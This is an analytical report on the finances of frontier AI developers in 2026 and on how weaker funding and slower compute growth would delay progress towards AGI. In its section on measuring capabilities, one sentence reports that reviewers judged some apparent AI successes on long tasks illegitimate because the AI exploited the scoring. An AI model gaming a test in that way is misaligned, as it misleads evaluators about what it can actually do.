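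Investors could, however, refuse to buy more shares. Anthropic's reserves, including its available credit and the money from its public offering, come to about $228 billion. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, its other cash costs didn't change, and it kept all its compute contracts, the company would spend an average of about $55 billion a year more than it took in. Its reserves would last about four years, provided lenders didn't withdraw the credit.

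The last motive is a belief that AGI is worth building for its own sake. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), so becoming richer may matter less to them than to most owners. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests and so have more freedom to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, contrasted them with Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's generous offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner.

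At its operating loss of $13.5 billion a quarter, OpenAI would use up its $110 billion funding round in about two years, or in 17 months if Amazon never paid the $35 billion it has held back. People who believe in AGI and don't need a return could fund a smaller research programme for much longer, but one on today's scale needs investors who expect their money back.

### Useful AI can still be unprofitable

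Even if AGI arrives, the companies that build it may not earn much from it. Suppose an AI system does work worth $100 to a customer and costs $5 to run. A developer without rivals might charge $60 and keep $55. If a rival offers an equally good system, competition might push the price down to $6. The customer would then gain $94 and the developer would keep $1.

How much value customers get today is uncertain. The Chinese article *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？* (许, June 2026) cites data from 2,444 companies, collected by the firm Entelligence.AI, showing that only 18 cents of each dollar spent on AI tokens produced something of value that reached users. Another 44 cents went on fixing bugs the AI had introduced, and the rest went on rework and review. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in four months, and its chief operating officer said he could not yet see a link between growing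 token use and real improvements to its products.

Customers may get more for their money as models improve, but developers have also been charging less. The prices in the table come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Cached text, which a model has already processed and can reuse, accounts for most of what coding agents consume.

| Price per million tokens, 2026 | New input | Cached input | Output |
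|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5 | $0.50 | $30 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol, September | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Anthropic Opus 5, July | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5, September | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna, June | $1 | $0.10 | $6 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna, September | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, and Woolf notes that it would otherwise have been worse value than a DeepSeek model. Programmers can switch models by changing a setting, so even customers who stay with OpenAI benefit from DeepSeek's prices. Patience likewise argues that open-weight models in general can set the price without winning much of the market.

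### Who gains when prices fall

*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that two indexes of token prices had fallen by about half from their 2026 peaks by October. An index from the data company Silicon Data was down 54%. An index from the spending-management company Ramp, based on what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, was down 48%.

If the price of tokens halves, customers have to use twice as many for revenue to stay the same. Ramp saw roughly this in August and September, when businesses used more tokens but spent no more on them. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). By contrast, Woolf reports that customers of Vercel, whose service gives programmers access to many models, spent more in total even though their cost per token fell by 57%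 between April and October.

The indexes probably overstate how much pricing power developers have lost, because they also fall when customers move to smaller models or reuse more cached text, even if no developer changes its prices.

Still, the effect on research budgets could be large. Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it halved its prices and its serving costs didn't change, usage that used to bring in $100 would bring in $50, leaving $35 after serving costs instead of $85. Usage would have to grow 2.4-fold to leave as much for research as before.

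But serving costs are also falling. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less compute to serve than Opus 5. Phillips argued in November that sustained profits were unlikely soon because chip rents were rising while token prices fell. But if rents rose 30% and a new model needed a third as much compute per token, each token would cost 57% less to serve. A developer could then halve its prices and still have a slightly better margin. Higher rents would still make research more expensive and shift some of AI's value to chip owners.

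Market shares can also change quickly. OpenAI had 70% of the two leading developers' combined annualized revenue at the start of 2026, but about 38% by October and November. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars in business spending between providers within a month. So far, though, most of this movement has been between the two leaders. In August they still had roughly half of Exponential View's estimate of industry revenue.

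### How long a lead is worth paying for

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports that cheap open-weight models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. Whether this destroys the leading developer's profits depends on what customers value. The paper calls a measure of performance "meek" if developers on small, fixed budgets eventually catch up on it, and "mighty" if they don't.

More precisely, let P(C) be performance with C units of effective compute, which includes gains from better chips and methods. The follower's compute multiplies by a each year and the leader's by a larger number, b. The measure is meek if

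P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

as the number of years, t, grows, for any starting compute C₀ and any such a and b. Every measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers eventually get close to it. Among measures without a maximum, only those that grow more slowly than log log C are meek, an extremely slow rate.

The same models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. The table compares two developers on a ten-step task and on their time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate. Length usually means the time a skilled person needs for the task, but here it means the number of steps.

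| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now: chance of a mistake per step | 0.1% | 0.2% | |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1 point |
| Steps completed half the time | 693 | 346 | 347 |
| Later: chance of a mistake per step | 0.01% | 0.04% | |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.3 points |
| Steps completed half the time | 6,931 | 1,733 | 5,198 |

Customers who need only short tasks would have less and less reason to pay for the leader's model, while those who want an AI to run a long project alone would have more. Kharazian's finding about the heaviest users suggests that many businesses are currently closer to the first group, since he said they could "use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done".

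AGI might also eventually favour followers, because it is defined as a threshold of capability. Once several developers have reached that threshold, the first can keep charging a high price only if customers want capability beyond it. If followers catch up in a year, a developer that spent $50 billion reaching AGI would have about a year to recover that money before prices fell towards running costs. A shortage of chips could keep prices high for longer, because followers also need compute to serve customers.

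Some customers will pay for even a tiny advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a contract that goes to whichever model performs best. A trading firm or a company defending itself against hackers may also find a small advantage worth paying for. In such markets, the leader can keep winning customers even when its rivals are almost as good.

### The leaders have kept growing

The main reply to worries about cheap rivals is that customers have had cheaper models available for years and still buy expensive ones. In September, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, about 180 times DeepSeek V4 Flash's April price. Its third-quarter revenue was still about 12 times that of a year earlier, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

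Anthropic's annualized revenue also kept growing after the September price cuts, rising by about 23% between the summer and the end of October. OpenAI made the deepest cuts in Woolf's list, and its annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months. Low prices may have helped it keep customers, but they were not enough to make its revenue grow.

This is good evidence that followers have not yet taken the leaders' revenue, but weaker evidence about profit. The shortage of compute has made it easier for every seller to charge more, and coding agents brought in many new customers. Anthropic's lead also proved fragile. Mowshowitz attributes part of its slower growth in the third quarter to customers' dislike of several of its models and to the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's adjusted margin also fell that quarter, but the largest price cuts came too late in September to explain much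 of the drop. The fourth quarter will be the first to show their full effect.

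## How weak revenue would reach AI developers' budgets

A developer that misses its sales targets doesn't have to cut research straight away. The effect would probably spread in this order:

1. Revenue falls short of the forecast.
2. Investors and lenders demand better terms or refuse to provide more money. Share prices react within a day, but a private funding round can drag on for months.
3. Rent and debt payments continue, some of them for 20 years.
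4. The developer covers the difference from its reserves, which might last one to several years.
5. It orders fewer chips and data centres. Its compute stops growing between six months and three years later.
6. If it still can't pay, lenders call on the suppliers that guaranteed its debts.

A cautious developer would take the fifth step early, while it still had cash. By December 2026, OpenAI had clearly reached the second.

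### OpenAI's missed target

Landymore notes that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that in October the company expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November it was still at September's level of about $50 billion, almost 20% below plan. That shortfall is consistent with the October forecast, since steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have reached about $63 billion by the end of November.

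Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report attributing the shortfall at least partly to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In the week to December 3, the model accounted for 5.9% of estimated customer spending on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release. But GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, so it can't explain why revenue failed to grow in October. Competition is a likelier cause for that month, because Anthropic's Opus 5.5 accounted for as much as 33.4% of OpenRouter spending in its fourth week.

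Most of the bad news comes from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported the revenue figures, and the Financial Times reported the trouble with fundraising. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) covered cash burn, the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash it takes in.

| Claim about OpenAI | Who said it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users | OpenAI |
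| Annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter | OpenAI |
| Advertising brings in $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier | OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar |
| Total annualized revenue is about $50 billion, flat for two months and almost 20% below plan | Unnamed sources |
| The company will burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
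| It has cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion | Press reports |
| It has $130 billion on its balance sheet | An unnamed source |

OpenAI has not publicly stated its total revenue. The advertising figure also comes from scaling up sales on Cyber Monday alone, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year.

OpenAI missed a recent, ambitious target, but it still expected $35 billion of revenue in 2026, about 16% more than in its earlier forecast (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*). Over the same period, its forecast for cash burn rose from $25 billion to $45 billion. OpenAI therefore needed more money in 2026 mainly because it spent more than planned, rather than because sales were weak. Weak sales matter more for 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion and still plans to burn $40 billion.

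Anthropic was growing quickly in the same months. Its annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, so the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI grew by about 8% that month even though OpenAI's was flat. Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter. By late October it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. If customers leave one developer for another, the money for research moves with them, but the industry as a whole needn't have less of it.

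### New money becomes harder to raise

In October, a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion below earlier estimates helped push the Nasdaq share index down 1.25%, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). Technology futures recovered the next day.

The December report hit OpenAI's suppliers harder. On December 4, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12%, Nvidia's fell 8% and Oracle's fell 7.8%. Nvidia had other problems, including a Senate hearing where its chief executive had testified the day before. Anthropic's shares hardly moved, which suggests that investors were worried more about OpenAI and the companies that depend on it than about demand for AI in general.

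OpenAI's funding round shows how slowly private funding can decline. In September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors didn't offer enough, so it lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion, and it gave investors more time. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that two investors thought OpenAI might have to go public at an even lower valuation.

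OpenAI could afford to raise $30 billion even at a much lower valuation. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, new investors would get 2.3% of the company for that amount, and at half that valuation they would get 4.6%. Existing shareholders would dislike the lower price, and OpenAI would have to give employees more shares to pay them the same amount. But the evidence so far is that OpenAI can still raise capital, though at a higher cost.

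Debt is also expensive for OpenAI, which has no credit rating. OpenAI's trouble has raised borrowing costs for Oracle, which has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply it with computing. Traders measure the risk of default by the price of credit default swaps, which insure against it. In July, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $198,000 a year (赵, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*). By December 4, the cost had reached a record $385,000 (BriefTea, *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*).

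Those prices imply a rough probability of default. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, an insurance price of 3.85% a year implies a yearly default risk of about 6.4% (3.85 / 0.6). The actual risk is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking on the risk.

Lenders had become nervous well before December. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) described investors buying protection in October against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* linked that month's record prices especially to data centres that rely on future revenue. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) reported that the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt reached a record in November. These record prices suggest some concern about AI infrastructure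 beyond OpenAI, although Anthropic's steady share price does not.

### Bills that don't fall with sales

OpenAI estimated earlier in 2026 that its agreements to buy computing would cost about $750 billion through 2030. If $50 billion of that falls in 2026, the rest averages $175 billion a year from 2027 through 2030, or 3.5 times the company's annualized revenue in November.

OpenAI's reserves give it some time. 杨 reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and Forlini's source put its balance sheet at $130 billion. At the planned burn of $40 billion a year, those amounts would last 2.5 to 3.25 years.

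That plan assumes $105 billion of revenue in 2027. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI spent everything it had planned, it would burn $95 billion and run out of money in about 13 to 16 months. Lower sales would also reduce the cost of serving customers, and if each missing dollar of sales saved 33 cents, the money would last about 16 to 20 months. OpenAI would almost certainly cut its plans before then, but it could keep its research going for a year or so while it tried to recover.

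AI developers' suppliers also have their own debts and commitments to pay. Oracle has $125.3 billion of debt and another $288 billion of commitments to rent data centres under leases that haven't started, according to CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). It doesn't expect positive free cash flow before December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 financial year starts. Oracle says it has all the funding it needs for the OpenAI contract, so the data centres it has already promised will probably go ahead. Financing further expansion would cost more. Oracle raised $43 billion for AI projects last year, and borrowing that much again at 8.47%, the recent yield on its 2031 bonds, would cost $3.6 billion a year in interest.

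Suppliers' guarantees pay out only after a default, and Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus doesn't start until 2028. But the guarantors may get into difficulty sooner. The rating agency S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a downgrade on November 25. On December 4, Nvidia disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls and missed the deadline for its quarterly report. The platforms it had launched in August to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure had invested nothing by November 19. New guarantees could therefore become scarce before any lender calls on an existing one.

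### How long it takes to stop building

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes a company to get more compute, from planning a project until it is ready for use.

| What the company needs | Amount invested in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
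| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new, advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in stages, checking whether each stage earns money before they pay for the next. Longer lead times delay that check, so Epoch AI predicted that growth in compute would soon slow. At the growth rate of the time, 2.2-fold a year, a developer would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Longer lead times would push that back to about 2035.

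The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted using figures from mid-2025 hasn't arrived, and OpenAI's yearly spending on compute has roughly tripled since then. Developers have also avoided some of the delay by renting capacity that other companies had already built. The lead times are better supported than the prediction, though they vary a lot. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site may take four to five years.

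Lead times would also delay the fall in compute in a slump. If a company's capacity triples every year and its data centres take two years to build, it has already started every building it needs for the next two years' growth. Cancelling all new projects today would not slow that growth until the third year.

Chips are easier to cancel, however, because companies order them later. A company that runs short of money a year before a site opens could finish the building and postpone the servers and networking, which make up about 63% of a typical site's cost. Its compute might then stop growing within about six months, unless a contract obliged it to take the chips, as Anthropic's lease of Google's chips does.

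Chips that are already running would mostly keep running, because they are cheap to operate once bought. Even if a developer went bankrupt, its landlord would want another tenant. A fall in investment would therefore slow or stop the growth of compute long before it reduced the amount in use.

### What a developer could do

Lantern, the invented developer, lost $30 million in its second year, when each dollar it spent on inference brought in $4 of revenue. The table shows what would happen if it tried different ways to eliminate the loss.

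| $ million | Revenue | R&D compute in use | All other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 140 | 90 | −30 |
| Raise prices 15% and keep every customer | 230 | 140 | 90 | 0 |
| Move $10 million of compute to serving customers, with buyers waiting | 240 | 130 | 100 | 10 |
| Move the same compute, with no new buyers | 200 | 130 | 100 | −30 |
| Halve research and cancel the compute | 200 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
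| Halve research but keep paying for the compute | 200 | 70 | 160 | −30 |

Raising prices would be hard for OpenAI. In the third quarter it had $10 billion of revenue and a $13.5 billion operating loss, so even if it had kept every customer, it would have needed prices 2.35 times as high to break even. Customers who moved to Opus 5.5 while OpenAI's prices were falling would be unlikely to accept such an increase. Advertising brings in revenue from users who don't pay, but even Friar's figure for it is only about 6% of total annualized revenue.

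Moving compute from research to customers works well for a company that is short of chips but does little for one that is short of customers. If Anthropic had had buyers waiting in the first half of 2026, moving a quarter of its R&D compute to them could have brought in about $11 billion more, assuming the same revenue per dollar of serving costs. According to Landymore's account of what insiders said, OpenAI's revenue stalled because customers weren't increasing their spending, so more serving capacity wouldn't solve the problem.

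Cutting research saves money only if the developer can cancel the compute, rent it out or let a contract expire. In the first half of 2026, cutting R&D computing and infrastructure costs by about 7% would have eliminated Anthropic's operating loss. OpenAI's losses probably exceed its whole R&D compute bill, so even cutting all of it would not eliminate them.

A developer can therefore become profitable by cutting the work that might lead to AGI. In the fifth row of the table, Lantern goes from a loss to a $40 million profit by halving its research. Its investors might be pleased for a year or two, until it lost customers to rivals' models. So commercial success doesn't guarantee funding for AGI, because the profit must be large enough to pay for research and the owners must want to spend it that way.

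Shifting research towards products would be less visible than cutting it. 虎嗅网 describes a memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that user numbers would no longer be the company's main measure of success before it went public. The new measure, "time-discounted revenue", favours work that brings in money soon. Under this policy, a researcher could keep the same budget but spend it on a product for next spring instead of a method that might take three years.

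OpenAI's research didn't seem short of resources that autumn. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In the four weeks to October 18, its active experimenters ran 1.68 times as many experiments each as in the previous year's baseline. These figures predate the worst news about revenue, so they show only that the shortfall hadn't affected research by then.

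### Finding a richer owner

A developer that can't raise money could merge with a rival or sell itself to a larger company. Two merged developers could train one frontier model instead of two and give it more compute. Their combined research spending would probably fall, since such a merger is meant to save money.

OpenAI would be difficult to buy. A large company could pay for it in shares, but would still need cash to cover its losses. Alphabet's free cash flow was $19.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, less than half of what OpenAI expected to burn that year. The buyer would also take on OpenAI's computing contracts, unless it waited for OpenAI to go bankrupt, because US law lets a bankrupt company abandon many of its contracts. Competition authorities might object to a merger between leading developers.

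An AI developer that already has a wealthy parent company is safer than one that has to find a parent during a crisis. Google DeepMind is in the strongest position. Its parent, Alphabet, had operating cash flow of about $42 billion in the third quarter, a rate of almost $170 billion a year. A research programme that spent $25 billion a year on compute, about half of OpenAI's planned compute spending, would take 15% of that. Alphabet could still pay for the programme if it built fewer data centres for cloud customers.

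Meta could probably continue too. Its cash shortfall in the third quarter was only about 3% of its revenue, so a modest cut in construction would close the gap. Amazon, which also trains its own models, would have to cut capital spending much further to cover its spending from its own cash flow. xAI already has a large parent, SpaceX, but the record price of insuring SpaceX's debt suggests that lenders don't see SpaceX as a safe source of money.

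These parent companies might be able to sustain research but not its present rate of growth. They would also have to be willing to keep funding it. If AI revenue were weak everywhere, Alphabet's shareholders might question its spending on frontier models, and its cloud business would be losing AI customers at the same time.

### Tests for a bubble

Funding can also dry up when revenue hasn't changed, if investors had been paying high prices mainly because they expected to sell to someone else for more. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, set out ways to test for this. They divide an asset's price, P, into its fundamental value, F, and a bubble, B:

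P = F + B

F is what the asset's future cash is worth today. B, the bubble, is the amount investors pay above F. B can last even if all investors are rational, provided they expect it to grow fast enough. Suppose investors want a 10% return and think there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble will burst and B will fall to zero. B must then grow by 37.5% in each year that it survives (1.10 / 0.80 = 1.375). B collapses if new buyers stop arriving, regardless of sales.

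Wang and Chen propose five steps for finding a bubble:

- Measure how much each company really depends on AI, since some only mention it in their marketing.
- Estimate F under several scenarios and compare it with the price. They call the gap, log P − log F, "residual exuberance".
- Check whether prices are growing explosively, meaning that they tend to rise faster the higher they get.
- Measure hype, using signs such as news coverage, search traffic and the number of new share sales.
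- Check whether AI revenue is high enough for the equipment to break even.

Residual exuberance depends on an analyst's estimate of what a company's future cash is worth. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If an analyst thinks its future cash is worth $1 trillion, residual exuberance is 0.41, which suggests a bubble. If another thinks it is worth $2 trillion, the result is −0.29 and the shares look cheap. A test for explosive prices doesn't require this estimate, but it can't distinguish a bubble from a business whose revenue is growing explosively, as Anthropic's did in early 2026.

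Wang and Chen conclude from a review of other evidence, without running the tests, that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in the valuations of private frontier developers, in application companies with thin profits and in speculative data centres. Leading chip makers and other large infrastructure companies have more support from revenue. This judgement is reasonable, but it dates from May 2026, and Wang and Chen don't measure how overpriced anything is.

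If valuations like OpenAI's are fragile, research at independent developers is more exposed than the industry's total spending suggests. OpenAI pays for its research partly by selling shares at such a valuation. A company that sells chips at a profit could survive a fall in its share price much more easily.

### The telecoms crash

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for an expected surge in internet traffic. Traffic grew, but far more slowly than capacity. US telecoms companies' capital spending fell by roughly half between 2000 and 2003, and several large network owners went bankrupt. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent money to their customers and lost some of it. Analysts estimated in the early 2000s that around 5% or less of the long-distance fibre in the United States was carrying traffic.

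Much of that fibre later carried online video and cloud computing, often for owners who had bought it cheaply rather than for the investors who had funded it. Wang and Chen conclude that infrastructure can be useful even when its investors paid too much or borrowed in the wrong way.

AI data centres resemble the fibre networks in their growing debt and in suppliers' help for customers. The biggest difference is how much of the equipment is used. Most of the fibre was unused from the start, while AI developers were still competing for chips in the autumn of 2026. That may be changing, since The Information reported in early December that some Nvidia servers were going unsold and rental rates were falling. The largest AI spenders also have profitable older businesses, which many of the failed telecoms companies lacked.

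Fibre lasts for decades, so it could sit unused until demand caught up, but AI chips become outdated much sooner. At the rate new chips are improving, a chip that sits idle for five years will offer only 27% as much computing per dollar of its original price as a new one. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value, but they make up little more than a third of a typical site's cost. So researchers would have to use cheap chips from an AI crash within a few years to benefit much from them.

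## How much a loss of funding would slow progress towards AGI

If AI companies lost funding, their compute would probably keep growing, only more slowly, because even a flat budget buys new chips every year.

The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, so chips installed during that year provide about 62% of it. The table assumes that chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year and, for simplicity, that none wear out.

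| World AI compute (today = 1) | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year | 2.6 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Spending halves, then stays flat | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Spending stops | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even if spending halved, the world would have 2.6 times as much compute after three years. A developer that rents its chips would gain less. On a flat budget, it could afford about 30% more compute each year, unless a slump pushed rental prices down faster.

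### From compute to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in compute would delay more capable AI. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has four quantities:

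- Y, the time horizon
- C, the compute used for training
- E, the compute used for experiments
- A, algorithmic efficiency, the number by which better methods multiply the value of training compute

Time horizon depends on training compute and methods together, so Y = F(A × C) for some function F. If better methods double A, a model trained on the same chips is as good as one trained with twice the compute. Methods improve through experiments:

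yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. The main result follows in three steps:

1. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which makes the growth rate of A equal to λ/β times the growth rate of E.
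2. Time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates. In this model, that can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that Y is proportional to (A × C)^γ for some constant γ.
3. The growth rate of Y is therefore γ times the combined growth rates of A and C. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, time horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Time horizon therefore grows in proportion to R&D compute. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a fall from fourfold growth a year (two doublings) to twofold growth (one doubling) halves the rate.

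Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, so g is multiplied by about 0.89. With these values, if compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that researchers observed. The next table starts from a doubling time of seven months.

| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time for a sixteenfold gain |
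|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 28 months |
| 3× | 9 months | 35 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 56 months |
| 1.5× | 24 months | 8 years |
| 1.3× | 37 months | 12 years |

A developer with a flat budget for rented chips would be in roughly the situation shown in the last row. If compute stopped growing, methods would still improve, but no longer exponentially. With β = 1, algorithmic efficiency that had been tripling each year would reach about 4.3 times its starting level after three years, instead of 27 times. The time horizon would slightly less than double in that time.

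Adding human researchers to the model changes its result only slightly. If staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

### A test on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes trained with the same methods, so within each family compute varies while A stays fixed. If the power law holds, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family.

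The researchers had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, and they inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. After they gave each model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest with too little data for its size. When the researchers adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.949.

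The test supports the link between training compute and time horizon, though two families are a small sample. It doesn't test whether experimental compute drives better methods, and about half of the predicted slowdown depends on that. A curve that flattens at larger scales fits the data slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. If the curve is right, each further gain needs more compute than the last, and a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress more than the main model predicts.

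### The forecast and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In that projection, OpenAI's compute keeps to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They forecast that AI would then complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

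A slowdown delays harder milestones more because less of the progress towards them happens before it starts. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, a milestone that is three doublings away when it rises arrives 21 months late, and one that is six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

OpenAI's plans have grown since then. The press report behind the forecast was headlined "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem", while in 2026 OpenAI estimated its computing agreements through 2030 at about $750 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Even if OpenAI makes every payment under the larger plan, its compute would grow about half as fast as before unless it signs more contracts. If it spends $50 billion in 2026 and the other $700 billion over the next four years, its spending grows by about 57% a year. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each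 year, its compute would roughly double each year, after quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025.

Time horizons have grown faster than the model implies. In January 2026, METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that they had doubled every 196.5 days (about six and a half months) since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a more recent estimate of 129 days for the period since 2023. A fall in doubling time from seven months to 129 days is a 65% rise in the growth rate. If time horizon grew in proportion to compute, compute would have had to grow almost tenfold a year to produce that rate, but OpenAI's grew only fourfold. Either something other than compute must have sped up progress, or the measurements overstate it.

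Measurements of AI capabilities may be unreliable at the top end. METR noted that its test set has few tasks that the latest models can't do. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, because the AI had exploited the scoring.

By October 2026, the best models had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability and three to four hours at 80%. If these horizons keep doubling every 129 days, the best models will manage month-long tasks at 50% reliability around the end of 2027 and at 80% in the autumn of 2028. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a slower trend and put month-long tasks at 80% reliability four years away, about when its author expected compute growth to slow. If the faster trend continues, AI will reach that milestone before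 the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 plan has had much effect.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The main objection to the model is that it leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress and that extra labour, human or artificial, doesn't help. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. If AI can do researchers' work, algorithms might keep improving after compute stops growing.

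The best evidence that AI already does some of this work comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

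This finding is important but fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks had clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

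Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double:

1. Capability comes from training compute and methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
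3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold increase, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, so their report is only weak evidence for it.

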